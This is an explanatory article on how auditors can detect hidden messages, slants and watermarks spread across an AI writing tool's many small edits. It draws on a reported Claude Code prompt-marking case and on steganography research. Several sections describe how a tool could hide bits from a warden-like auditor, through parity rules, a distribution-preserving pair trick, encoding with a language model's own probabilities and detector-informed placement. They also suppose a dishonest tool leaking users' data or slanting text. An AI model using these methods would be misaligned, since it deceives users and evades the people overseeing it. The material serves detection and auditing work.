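# Auditing an AI writing tool for hidden patterns spread across many small edits

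## How small edits can carry a hidden pattern

Most of the edits an AI writing tool makes to a user's text are small, such as a comma, a synonym or a new order for two clauses. For many of them, the user would have accepted a different choice, so a tool that makes these choices by a secret rule can build up a pattern that no single edit reveals. The pattern may be a hidden message, which is information encoded in the choices for a receiver who knows how to read it. It may instead be a slant, which is a shift of meaning, tone or emphasis in the same direction across many edits. Auditors looking for either have to test edits from many documents together, because one document seldom holds enough evidence. The research field that studies how to hide messages so that no one notices they exist is called steganography.

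### The markers in Claude Code

In June 2026 developers found a small hidden channel, a way of passing information through text or software not openly meant to carry it, in Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic that runs on the programmer's own computer. A Reddit user, LegitMichel777, exposed it first, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026). *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (Thereallo, 2026) printed the code. Thereallo, an independent developer, was inspecting an installed copy (version 2.1.196) for privacy reasons and found a function that altered one line of the system prompt, the instructions and context that the program sends to the model with the user's request. The line read "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Under certain conditions the program replaced the apostrophe with a near-identical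 character and changed the hyphens in the date to slashes.

For anyone who connected straight to Anthropic's servers the function did nothing. It acted only when the user had set a custom address for the model, as people do with corporate gateways, local proxies and resellers. The program then checked whether the host name was on a built-in list of domains, whether it contained a keyword for a Chinese AI lab or service, such as "deepseek" or "zhipu", and whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 entries on the domain list and reproduced the marked lines on a local machine. The apostrophe depended on the host name:

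| Host name in the custom address | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| No match | ' (the plain typewriter form) |
| On the domain list | ’ (the curly form) |
| Contains a lab keyword | ʼ (a modifier letter) |
| Both | ʹ (a prime-like modifier letter) |

The separator carried the time zone, with slashes for the two Chinese zones and hyphens for the rest of the world.

Four apostrophes and two separators make eight possible lines, which can carry at most three bits, one for each yes-or-no check the program ran. The actual amount could be less because every user of the official address also sent the plain line, so whoever received it could not tell an unlisted proxy from no proxy.

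Thariq Shihipar, who works on the Claude Code team, called the feature "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The Washington Post (2026) described it as software to unmask Chinese rivals that Anthropic suspected of hijacking its technology. Schmalbach found the function missing from version 2.1.90 and present in 2.1.91, which The Decoder dates to 2 April, slightly later than the launch date Shihipar gave. Shihipar said that the team now had stronger protections and that the next release would drop the code. A week later, Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) noted that the company had acknowledged the marker and moved to remove it, but had published no detailed account. Both developers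 granted that Anthropic had good reason to look for resellers, but they objected to the concealment, since a documented field in the request would have done the same job.

The marks were in the tool's own prompt and changed nothing in users' documents. They are unrelated to the scheme for marking model output in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic, so the evidence covers only what the program did on the user's machine. Whether a given mark reached Anthropic depended on whether the proxy passed the prompt along intact. The case is therefore limited as evidence about AI editing, but it does show that a commercial tool used ordinary punctuation as a channel for about three months before outsiders exposed it by reading the program. A language model that edits prose has no equivalent function to read. Its habits lie in a very large set of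 numerical weights, so an auditor has to work mostly from the edits.

### Free choices

The date line could carry a mark because nobody cares which kind of apostrophe "Today's" has. This is a free choice, meaning a point in an edit where two or more options would serve the user equally well. Whether to put a comma after "In 2019" is also a free choice for most writers, but whether to include the word "not" never is.

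A free choice among *k* equally likely options can stand for any of *k* different things, so it can carry log₂ *k* bits. Two options give one bit, four give two, and eight give three. When the tool makes several such choices, their capacities add up, because the number of possible combinations is the product of the numbers of options. Ten two-way choices allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so together they can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

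Real options are seldom equally likely. Suppose that a tool, left to its habits, writes "begin" nine times in ten and "start" the tenth time. The right measure is then the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of option *i*. With equal probabilities this comes to log₂ *k* again, and with unequal ones it comes to less: 0.47 bits for the nine-to-one choice. The same correction applies to Claude Code. To take made-up figures, if 97 per cent of requests had the plain date line and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven forms, the average request would have carried about 0.28 bits.

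### What in an edit can act as a carrier

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods of hiding a message by modifying an existing text into three kinds: changing the format, changing words, and rewriting whole sentences. An editing tool can use all three, and it can also hide a message in the way it corrects mistakes.

Readers are least likely to notice edits to characters and spacing. An apostrophe can be straight or curly, and a space can be ordinary or non-breaking. If each gap between words in a 500-word text can hold either kind of space, the text can carry nearly 500 bits and look the same on screen. The idea predates AI writing tools. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) repeat a story that Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet papers in the 1980s, had word processors encode their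 identity in the word spacing so that she could trace disloyal ministers. Retyping the text destroys such a pattern, and any program that lists the characters in a file exposes it.

Patterns hidden in punctuation survive retyping. A tool can join two clauses with a semicolon or split them with a full stop, and it can include or omit the comma before the last "and" of a list. Commas can carry less hidden information than their number suggests, though, because readers expect consistency. Using the list comma in one paragraph and dropping it in the next would look careless, so an inconspicuous tool can encode only one bit per document in that choice, rather than one per list.

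Synonyms, such as "help" and "assist" or "about" and "approximately", are more plentiful, but few pairs are interchangeable in every sentence. "Said" and "claimed" both report speech, but "claimed" casts doubt on the speaker, so a tool can't swap one for the other without changing the meaning.

Word order can carry several bits of hidden information in a single sentence. Choosing between "Yesterday the committee met" and "The committee met yesterday" can encode one bit. A list of five items with no natural sequence has 5! = 120 possible orders, so it can encode 6.9 bits if the user does not mind the rearrangement.

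A tool can also hide a pattern in its choice of which faults to correct. Some faults are matters of taste, such as a split infinitive or "which" where a strict editor would write "that", so the tool is free to correct them or not. Leaving a plain spelling mistake is bad service, but a tool could still do it on purpose. If it leaves one of twenty mistakes in a draft, the position of that mistake carries log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. An auditor who had only the finished text would attribute the mistake to the author. To see that the tool passed over it, the auditor needs a before-and-after pair, meaning the user's original passage and the version the tool returned. Even then, the tool may not have left it on purpose, since honest tools also miss mistakes.

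A receiver who sees only the finished article cannot tell which commas the author typed and which the tool added, so the sender and receiver need a rule that works on the finished text alone. They might count the commas after opening phrases in each paragraph and let an odd number stand for 1 and an even number for 0. If a paragraph's count would give the wrong digit, the tool adds or withholds one optional comma, and it can choose the least noticeable one. Anderson and Petitcolas describe parity checks like this as a practical way to make a hidden message harder to detect.

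### How much room an editing tool has

A tool that makes ten free choices between two options in each document makes 10,000 such choices over 1,000 documents. Together they can hold at most 10,000 bits, which is 1,250 characters at eight bits each, or roughly 200 words of English.

A thousand documents can carry a hidden message of only two hundred words, but many secrets are shorter. The ten bits in a single document can identify one user among 1,024. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in 26 documents. The Claude Code marker encoded the answers to its three questions in one line.

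Several things can reduce the capacity below 10,000 bits. If the choices are split nine to one instead of evenly, the maximum falls to about 4,700 bits. Users also reject some edits and revise others, some documents never reach the receiver, and the rest may arrive out of order. The sender has to use some of the capacity to correct for these problems. Sending every bit five times, the crudest remedy, leaves 2,000 bits out of 10,000.

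The kind of editing matters more than any of this. Proofreading keeps most of the user's words, so the tool has a free choice only where something needs fixing and more than one fix would work. Yan and colleagues find the same limit across older methods of hiding messages in existing text, which have low embedding capacity because the text has limited redundancy. When the tool rewrites a passage, it chooses almost every word. If a rewrite of a 500-word passage leaves even one bit of choice per word, it has room for 500 bits, compared with ten for the proofread version.

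Rewriting also lets a sender hide a pattern better. According to the survey, modified texts are vulnerable to statistical detection, whereas some methods that generate text from scratch leave the model's word probabilities unchanged. Four of the six generation methods the survey compares do this. However, the sender and receiver must share both the language model and the prompt. When a tool rewrites a text, the prompt includes the user's draft, which the reader of a published article does not have.

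A tool can avoid the condition by hiding fewer bits. Sender and receiver agree on a key, the secret value that decides which free choices carry the pattern and lets its holder read it. A keyed function assigns every possible sentence a 0 or a 1, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key. The tool composes a sentence as it normally would, computes its bit, and composes another version if the bit is wrong. On average, this takes two attempts. A 25-sentence passage then carries 25 bits instead of several hundred, but the receiver needs only the key and the finished text, not the draft. This method works poorly for a proofreading tool. Many of the user's sentences need no change, so the tool has no second version to try, and about half of those sentences will have the wrong bit.

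### The auditor as warden

Researchers have studied this contest since 1983, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories framed it as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners, usually called Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter and will stop the correspondence at the first sign of a cipher. Alice must therefore hide her message in a letter that looks innocent, and Bob must know how to find it.

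According to Anderson and Petitcolas, Simmons used the prison story as cover to get academics to look at a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to verify arms control treaties. A sensor might report how many missiles there were, but it must not reveal where they were. Each country therefore had to work out what information the other's equipment could secretly send out in the readings that the treaty allowed. A writing tool is in much the same position as those sensors. It is someone else's equipment, it works among the user's private documents, and it is allowed to produce one kind of output.

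Here the sender is the tool, or whoever shaped its behaviour. The receiver is anyone who sees the finished documents and holds the key, and the auditor is the warden. The user supplies the draft and sends out the edited version without knowing that it contains a hidden pattern. A vendor whose own servers process the drafts has little need to leak their contents this way, because it has already seen them. The risk is more serious when the tool runs inside an organisation's closed network, or when a third party has tampered with the model.

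Auditors can compare a draft before and after editing to separate the tool's words from the user's. This gives them an advantage over Alice's warden, who never sees the letter she would have written with nothing to hide. But the comparison does not show what an honest tool would have done with the same draft. For that, auditors need a reference distribution, which is how often a tool that hides nothing would choose each option. They usually have to estimate it.

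Anderson and Petitcolas distinguish a passive warden, who only watches messages, from an active one, who also alters them. Wartime postal censors reworded telegrams to destroy any hidden message. When one censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording had carried a hidden message.

Cryptographers assume that the opponent, here the warden, knows the method, and they let secrecy rest on the key alone, a principle Auguste Kerckhoffs set down in 1883. The Claude Code marker was weak by that standard because it had no key. Its domain list was lightly scrambled to keep it out of a casual text search, and once developers had unscrambled it, anyone could read every mark. A well-made keyed scheme would stay secret even if its code were published.

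A hidden pattern could survive any amount of testing by people without the key. Suppose a tool normally writes "begin" nine times in ten and "start" the rest of the time. If it used each choice to send a full bit, "start" would jump from 10 per cent of cases to 50, and an auditor with a reference distribution would soon notice. A slower method takes the choices two at a time. The tool produces each pair according to its usual habit. If both words are the same, it leaves the pair alone, and the pair carries no information. If they differ, the two orders are equally probable, at 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 each, so the tool can use whichever order stands for the next bit. The receiver skips the matching pairs and reads the mixed ones. As long as the message is encrypted, and so looks random, every pair turns up exactly as often as it would from a tool with no hidden message.

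This considerably reduces how much the sender can hide. Mixed pairs make up 18 per cent of the total, which comes to 0.09 bits per choice, or about 900 bits for the 10,000 choices in the earlier example. Longer blocks raise this rate, and *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* shows that it can approach the Shannon entropy of the source as the blocks grow. The paper also states that the warden cannot distinguish texts with a message from texts without one if both have the same distribution, so examining more documents does not help.

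The pair trick assumes that the two choices are independent and equally lopsided, which may not be true in real prose. If the tool almost always writes "begin" before some nouns but only half the time before others, swapping the words between two such places leaves the totals unchanged but puts "start" where the tool rarely uses it. An auditor with a good enough model of the tool's habits could catch that. In 1998, Anderson and Petitcolas described a contest in which the sender relies on redundancy that the warden cannot model, and the warden may be willing to work harder than the sender expected. Language models have probably helped the sender, because a model computes its own probabilities at every word, while the auditor has to estimate them from outside.

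### A message and a slant leave different traces

A slant is aimed at ordinary readers rather than a recipient who knows a secret code, so it must involve choices that affect what those readers take from the text. Suppose a tool edits political reporting and changes "said" to "claimed" in 60 of every 100 quotations from one party and 40 of every 100 from the other. An editor could defend any one of the changes, and someone who reads a single article will probably not suspect a pattern. But each "claimed" visibly casts doubt on the quotation, and anyone who counts the changes can find the difference between the two rates. Better concealment cannot remove this evidence, because making the rates equal would also remove the slant.

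A tool can hide a message in its edits without changing how often it picks each option. The receiver reads the message from which option appears in which place, and the options may mean the same thing to everyone else.

If the tool changed "said" to "claimed" every time for one party and never for the other, the slant would be as strong as possible, but a receiver would learn nothing from the edits. A choice with only one possible outcome has a capacity of log₂ 1 = 0 bits. By contrast, a message that uses the full capacity of its two-way choices picks each option about half the time and doesn't push readers in either direction.

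Tests for a slant and tests for a hidden message can each miss what the other finds. An auditor who compares how often the tool uses each word will clear a tool that hides a message by switching between interchangeable words without changing how often each appears. An auditor who searches the sequence of choices for a code may find nothing in a tool that consistently favours one party. Both tests would catch some tools, such as one that hides a message clumsily enough to disturb the word frequencies, or one that hides it in loaded words such as "claimed" while also leaning one way on average. The auditor still has to check the same before-and-after pairs separately for each pattern. Anybody with enough pairs and a fair comparison can try to determine whether the edits move the meaning in one direction more than an honest tool's would. Finding a message means determining whether the arrangement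 of harmless options depends on a key, which may be impossible without that key.

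## How weak evidence adds up across many documents

A pooled test, which combines evidence from many documents in one calculation, can find a bias of a couple of percentage points, but some hidden messages leave no evidence to pool. The number of documents the test needs depends on the size of the bias, how similar the documents are, and how well the auditor knows what a tool with no hidden pattern would do.

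### A bias of two percentage points

Take a free choice between two options, A and B. An honest tool picks A half the time and a biased tool picks it 52 per cent of the time. An auditor counts the As among *N* independent choices. From an honest tool the count will be about *N*/2, with a standard deviation of √*N*/2. The biased tool adds 0.02*N* to it on average. The z-score measures that excess in standard deviations, so its expected value is

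z = 0.02*N* ÷ (√*N*/2) = 0.04√*N*.

The excess grows in proportion to *N* and the chance variation only in proportion to √*N*, so with enough choices the excess wins. With ten choices in each document, the numbers are:

| Documents | Choices | Expected As, honest tool | Expected As, biased tool | Standard deviation | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 520 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
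| 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 50 | 4.0 |
| about 1,563 | 15,625 | 7,813 | 8,125 | 62.5 | 5.0 |

In a single document the bias amounts to a fifth of one choice, which nobody could notice. Over 15,625 choices the biased tool's expected score is 5, which an unbiased tool would reach by chance about once in 3.5 million audits. That figure applies only to one pattern named in advance, because an auditor who tests thousands of patterns will find some high scores by chance. The biased tool's score also varies, so it would fall below 5 in about half of audits this size. An auditor who flagged any score of 3 or more would catch the biased tool about 98 per cent of the time and wrongly flag an unbiased one about once in 740 audits.

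The number of documents needed to find a bias rises quickly as the bias gets smaller. If a tool picks A 51 per cent of the time, reaching the same score takes four times as many choices, or about 6,250 documents.

Relative entropy, also known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives the same result in another form. An A is 0.52/0.50 = 1.04 times as probable from the biased tool as from the honest one, and a B is 0.96 times as probable. The average logarithm of this ratio, when the tool really is biased, is

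D = 0.52 ln(0.52/0.50) + 0.48 ln(0.48/0.50) ≈ 0.0008 nats per choice,

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. For independent choices the divergences simply add up. One document supplies 0.008 nats, which would move an auditor from even odds to about 1.008 to 1. The full 15,625 choices supply 12.5 nats, and e^12.5 corresponds to odds of about 270,000 to 1. For small biases the total divergence is half the square of the expected z-score, and here 5²/2 is indeed 12.5.

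A tool hiding a well-encrypted message would still pick A half the time. A steady 52 per cent therefore points to a slant, a badly made hidden message or a mistaken assumption about how often an honest tool would pick A.

### Repeated authors and topics

The arithmetic above treats every choice as independent, but real edits are correlated because the tool's choices depend on the draft. If A is "assist" and B is "help", even a tool with no hidden pattern may write "assist" more often for an author with a formal style.

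Suppose the honest rate averages 50 per cent across all authors but varies between them with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Two choices made for the same author then have a correlation ρ of 0.05² ÷ 0.25 = 0.01. Statisticians correct for such clusters with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of choices per author. If each author supplied 50 documents, *m* is 500 and the design effect is about 6. The 15,625 choices are equivalent to about 2,600 independent ones, and the expected z-score drops from 5 to 2. An auditor who kept using the simple formula would see an honest tool score above 5 about once in 50 audits, instead of once in 3.5 million.

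Getting back to a true score of 5 would take about 9,400 documents from 187 authors. More documents from the same authors would help very little, since no author's work can count for more than 1/ρ = 100 independent choices. Shared topics have the same effect, because fifty reports on one court case will contain many of the same phrases for the tool to edit. An auditor who can run a trusted reference tool on the same drafts can avoid much of the loss, because the author's style and subject affect both tools in similar ways and largely cancel out in the comparison.

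### Relative entropy as a definition of security

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned this kind of reasoning into a definition of security. The warden sees a message and has to decide between two explanations for it. Either it came from the distribution of innocent messages, P_C, or it came from the distribution of messages with something hidden in them, P_S. Cachin calls a system ε-secure against a warden who only watches if

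D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x)/P_S(x)] ≤ ε,

and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. (The worked example had the two distributions the other way round, which makes almost no difference when they are so close.)

This definition is useful because it covers every test the auditor could devise. Processing data cannot increase the relative entropy between its two possible sources, so an auditor who reduces thousands of edits to a word count or a verdict may lose evidence but cannot create any. The relative entropy therefore sets a lower bound on the auditor's errors. If the auditor must never accuse an honest tool, the probability of missing a dishonest one is at least 2^(−ε). For one document from the 52 per cent tool, that minimum is 99.2 per cent. For 1,563 documents it is about four in a million, which gives the tool almost no protection.

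Cachin applies a standard result called Stein's lemma to *n* independent messages, each contributing a divergence of ε. With the false-alarm rate held fixed, the best test's probability of a miss shrinks roughly as 2^(−*n*ε), so any constant divergence, however small, will become detectable with enough messages.

The definition compares the two distributions given outside circumstances that everyone knows, such as the news or the weather. For a writing tool, the user's draft is such a circumstance, so a tool that hides a message must get the proportions of "begin" and "start" right for each kind of draft, not only overall.

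Cachin acknowledged that the guarantee is only as good as its description of innocent messages. If innocent messages consisted of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure by the definition, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. For an auditor, the description of innocent messages is the reference distribution.

### The square root law

A constant bias always becomes detectable with enough documents, so a careful sender will use a smaller share of the choices as their number grows. How much information can it still send?

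Suppose an honest tool picks option A with probability *p*. A tool with something to hide uses a share *r* of its choices for the message, and in those it picks A with probability *q*. Its overall rate is *p* + *r*(*q* − *p*). For small *r*, the divergence per choice is approximately

D ≈ *r*²(*q* − *p*)² ÷ 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The divergence is zero when *r* is zero and can never be negative, so its curve is flat at that point. It therefore has no linear term and grows as *r*² when *r* is small. Halving the share of choices used halves the message but cuts the evidence to a quarter.

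Over *N* choices, the length of the message grows as *Nr* and the evidence against the tool grows as *Nr*². To keep the evidence constant, the sender has to shrink *r* in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the total message grows only as √*N*. If each document has a fixed number of choices, the total message the sender can safely hide grows as the square root of the number of documents.

Suppose the tool normally writes "begin" nine times in ten, but only half the time where it hides a full bit, and the sender will accept an expected z-score of 1, or a total divergence of 0.5 nats. With ten choices per document, the tool can send 75 bits in 1,000 documents, 150 bits in 4,000 and 750 bits, or fewer than 100 characters, in 100,000. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) give the general rule in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, which is that four times as much cover material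 has room for only twice the message at the same risk. They also use an inequality which shows that, at a total divergence of 0.5 nats, the auditor's false-alarm and miss rates must add up to at least 50 per cent, whatever test the auditor chooses.

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) outlines a proof of the square root law for a simple cover, a row of independent black or white pixels. If the hidden message grows faster than the square root of the number of pixels, some detector can reach any desired accuracy once the row is long enough. If it grows more slowly, every detector ends up close to guessing. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extends the result to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, which is a little closer to prose. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný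 and colleagues, 2008) reports experiments with three real methods of hiding data, in which the performance of the detectors of the day followed the law.

One version of the square root law requires the key to grow at least in proportion to the message, because a short key leaves too few possible hiding places. This requirement matters less in practice than it sounds, since the theorem proves only that a detector exists, and a detector that had to try every 256-bit key would be useless to an auditor.

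The law also limits how far a tool can slant its choices while keeping its expected z-score at 1. In the 52 per cent example, it can shift about √*N*/2 choices towards A, which is 50 in 10,000 or 500 in a million. Spread over 100,000 documents, 500 shifted choices come to one for every 200 documents, and few readers would come across one.

### Pooled tests in practice

The practical study of pooling goes back to Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*. Ker imagines a criminal who splits a secret into pieces and hides them among the pictures on a hard disk. The police have a detector, but it gives so many false alarms that they would expect a few positive results among thousands of pictures even if nothing were hidden, so they need one verdict on the whole collection.

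Ker assumed a detector that estimates how full of hidden data each picture is, and compared several ways to combine the estimates. The simplest counts the estimates above zero, and another averages them. The most elaborate, a likelihood ratio test, fits both the share of pictures that contain hidden data and the amount in each, then measures how much better this fit explains the estimates than assuming no hidden data.

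Ker used 14,000 photographs and hid data in the lowest-order bits of their pixels, a well-studied and fairly weak method. Batches ranged from 10 to 4,000 pictures, and the study took tens of millions of hiding and detection runs. A detector set to catch half of the completely full pictures still gave a false alarm on about 2 in every 10,000 clean ones. Pooling made far smaller amounts detectable. Detection was poor with 10 pictures when the hidden data took up 1 per cent of total capacity, with 100 pictures at 0.3 per cent, and with 1,000 at 0.1 per cent. Above each of these batch sizes, reliability rose quickly. Each tenfold increase in batch size lowered the borderline percentage by a factor of about three, which fits the square root law well, since the square root of ten is 3.2.

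Ker found that whether the sender should spread the message thinly over all the files or pack it into a few depends on the test. If the test counts positive results, the sender should pack, because a full picture adds no more to the count than a nearly empty one that also tests positive. If the test uses an average, the choice makes no difference. Against the likelihood ratio test, in theory, the sender should spread very small messages thinly and pack larger ones. A writing tool could similarly bias a few choices in every document, or leave 99 documents unaltered and use every free choice in the hundredth.

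An auditor will not usually know which of these strategies the tool uses. Zakaria, Chaumont and Subsol (2019), in *Pooled Steganalysis in JPEG*, tested whether not knowing the strategy makes detection worse. They used six known spreading strategies and sets of 2 to 200 images, and trained one classifier on the pattern of scores that all six produce. It did better than taking the average or the highest score, and came close to a classifier built for the strategy the sender was using. An auditor of a writing tool could copy the approach by planting messages in a trusted tool's edits in several ways and training a classifier on the results. This would give less assurance against a strategy left out of the training.

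Averaging also works less well when some errors are extreme. In Ker's photographs, the detector's errors included enough extreme values that their variance may have been infinite, in which case averaging gains strength more slowly as pictures are added. Counting choices of A and B avoids this problem because each choice adds at most one to a count. The problem can return if the auditor scores each document with a classifier and averages the scores.

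Most of this research used images, which have hundreds of thousands of pixels, whereas an edited page may offer only ten choices. Wilson, Blunsom and Ker applied the idea to text in 2015. They tried to detect messages that a system had hidden in tweets by paraphrasing the tweets, and they combined the evidence from each user's tweets to decide whether that user was hiding anything.

*Steganographer Identification* (Wu, 2019) reviews methods for finding which of many users is hiding data in their files, without training on known examples. These methods describe each user's files by statistical features, measure how much the users differ, and look for an outlier. Wu judges that they work well against older hiding techniques, which do not adapt to the content of each picture. The equivalent for writing tools would be to compare many installations of the same product. That could expose a single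 tampered copy, but not a pattern that every copy shares.

### How well the auditor must know the honest tool

In a large sample, a small error in the auditor's assumptions can make an honest tool look guilty. Suppose an honest tool picks A in 51 per cent of documents, but the auditor assumes 50 per cent. After 62,500 documents, the tool's expected z-score is 5, and it keeps rising as more documents are added.

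Ker ran into this problem. On the 14,000 photographs, the detector's average error was a harmless 0.00018. On some other kinds of picture, such as colour images that had never been compressed, it was 0.005 or more, which was enough to cause many false alarms when large batches were pooled. No pooled test could distinguish a detector that reads 0.005 too high from a sender who fills 0.5 per cent of every picture, because both give the same results. Calibrating the detector on the right kind of picture removed the problem. The equivalent for a writing tool is to estimate the reference distribution separately for each kind of document, instead of applying rates from news articles to legal contracts.

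An auditor who cannot calibrate that precisely can allow for the largest plausible error and raise the alarm only when the deviation exceeds it. This prevents false accusations, but it also lets the sender keep hiding data within that margin indefinitely. If the auditor knows only that an honest tool writes "begin" between 89 and 91 per cent of the time, a tool whose natural rate is 90 per cent can use 2.5 per cent of its choices to carry one full bit each and stay within the range. It can send 250 bits in 1,000 documents and 2,500 in 10,000, and the total keeps growing in proportion to the number of documents.

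Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, proved a result of this kind for noisy communication lines. Alice either stays silent or transmits to Bob, and a warden listens over a noisier line than Bob's. If everyone knows the noise levels exactly, the number of bits she can send undetected is proportional to the square root of the transmission time. If they know only the range in which the noise lies, it is proportional to the time itself. The square root law therefore holds only if the auditor's reference distribution keeps getting more accurate as the sample grows.

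A sender can also exceed the law's limit, at least for a while, by choosing where to hide the message. In experiments reported in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025), the sender ran a detector on the available images and put most of the message into those where hiding data barely changed the detector's output. For sets of up to 16,000 images, the safe message grew roughly as *n*^0.85 instead of *n*^0.5, so four times as many images could hold about 3.2 times as much. Their explanation is that the detector barely responds to hidden data in a fair number of images. The advantage generally shrank when the sender and the warden used different detectors, regardless of whose was better, which gives auditors a reason to keep the details of their tests private.

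### When the distributions match exactly

The square root law assumes that the sender disturbs the statistics of the cover at least slightly. The pair trick with "begin" and "start" leaves those statistics unchanged when its assumptions hold, so the divergence stays at zero no matter how many documents an auditor pools. Wang and Moulin (2008), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, call a system perfectly secure when its output has exactly the same distribution as the cover. In such a system, the amount a sender can hide grows in proportion to the number of documents. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, treats the law as a rule of thumb only for imperfect systems.

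Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a perfectly secure system for complex media such as photographs, because neither side has perfect knowledge of how such covers arise. A sender who alters a photograph has to guess at the statistics of cameras, lenses and scenes.

A language model removes most of the guesswork. The innocent text is the model's own output, and at each step the model computes the probability of every possible next word. An honest tool then uses random numbers to choose among them. A tool that hides a message can use encrypted bits in their place. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the next word:

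| Next word | Probability | Encrypted bits that select it |
|---|---|---|
| but | 1/2 | 0 |
| however | 1/4 | 10 |
| yet | 1/8 | 110 |
| still | 1/8 | 111 |

The tool writes "but" if the next encrypted bit is 0, "however" if the next two are 10, and so on. Encrypted bits behave like coin flips, so "but" appears half the time and "however" a quarter of the time, the same rates as in a tool that hides nothing. Each choice carries 1.75 bits on average, which is the full Shannon entropy of this distribution. A receiver with the same model and the same preceding text can work out the table and recover the bits.

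This falls slightly short of perfect security. Real probabilities are seldom powers of two, and careless rounding leaves a small difference from honest output that an auditor could detect by pooling many documents. The encryption looks random only to people who cannot break it, and the sender must never use the same stretch of encrypted bits twice. The method also assumes that an honest tool chooses words at random, but some tools always choose the most probable word. If such a tool wrote "yet" where "but" was more probable, an auditor with a copy of the model could spot the change from a single document.

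A slant cannot be hidden this way, because it has to change the distribution. A pooled test will find any slant of constant strength if it has enough varied documents and an accurate reference distribution.

### A watermark that is weak in every text

A designer may also want the evidence in each document to be weak. Many watermarks for language models favour certain words throughout a text, which lets the key holder identify a single text as the model's with high confidence. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, built one that instead lets the key holder estimate what fraction of a large collection came from the model, while revealing little about any one text.

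Their Red-Green Sequence watermark uses the key to label every possible response green or red, typically with half of each. The tool generates a response in the normal way. If it is green, the tool returns it. If it is red, the tool returns it with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise starts again, up to a limit of 20 attempts. The number ε sets the strength of the watermark. For any key and any text *y*, the method guarantees that

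e^(−ε) *p*(*y*) ≤ Pr(tool returns *y*, given the key) ≤ e^ε *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the probability that the same model would produce *y* without a watermark. This is a form of local differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can reveal. At ε = 1 the watermark can make a text at most 2.7 times more or less probable.

When the model has many possible responses to choose from, about 73 per cent of watermarked texts are green at this setting, compared with 50 per cent of other texts. Watermarked texts are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to be green, so a writer whose text is green can plausibly deny using the tool. But the share of green texts in a whole collection gives an estimate of how many the tool wrote. If 57 per cent are green, the tool wrote about (0.57 − 0.50) ÷ (0.73 − 0.50), or 30 per cent, of the collection.

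Han and Hashimoto tested this with four small open models. In the main experiment, the models continued passages from web pages, and the researchers mixed watermarked and unwatermarked texts in sets of 2,000, of which between 10 and 90 per cent were watermarked. At ε = 1, the mean squared error was 0.0019, or a typical error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the average bias was 0.0038. A harder test used only 100 essays at a time, all written to the same prompt. With the looser setting of ε = 2, the mean squared error was 0.0113, or a typical error of about 11 points, and the average bias was 0.004. Results were worse for computer code than for essays because the models had fewer ways to write it.

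Repeated topics reduced accuracy here as well. In one experiment, the researchers kept the total at 500 texts but varied the number of prompts used to generate them from 1 to 100. The error fell consistently as the number of prompts increased.

The design has a practical weakness for an editing tool, because the label depends on the exact wording of the part of the response that the key covers. A user who changes one word there gives the text a new random label. The privacy guarantee also covers only one response at a time, and Han and Hashimoto do not claim that it holds under unlimited use by the same person. At ε = 1, each varied, unaltered text gives the key holder about 0.11 nats of evidence. If one person published about 113 such texts, the key holder would have as much evidence about that person as 1,563 documents give against the 52 per cent tool.

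## Keyed watermarks, tested with and without the key

A watermark is a keyed statistical pattern in word choice that marks where a text came from. It is the only kind of hidden pattern that AI companies now openly build into their writing tools. Like a hidden message, it is encoded in wording choices the tool is free to make, but it usually indicates only whether a particular company's model helped produce the text. Anyone with the key can check a long passage with a short calculation. Without the key, an auditor can detect some watermarks by querying the tool thousands of times, but cannot detect others.

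### Green lists

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, but the examples here treat every token as a whole word. Most watermarks interfere with the random draw that picks each token.

In the green-list method, which dates from 2023, the tool feeds the secret key and the preceding word or words into a hash function. This is a formula whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The output splits the vocabulary into green words and red words, often half and half. The tool multiplies the weight of each green word by a fixed factor, e^δ, before choosing the next word. If there are only two candidates, equally likely, and one is green, δ = 2 raises the green word's probability from 50 to 88 per cent. The split depends on the preceding words, so "begin" may be green in one sentence and red in the next.

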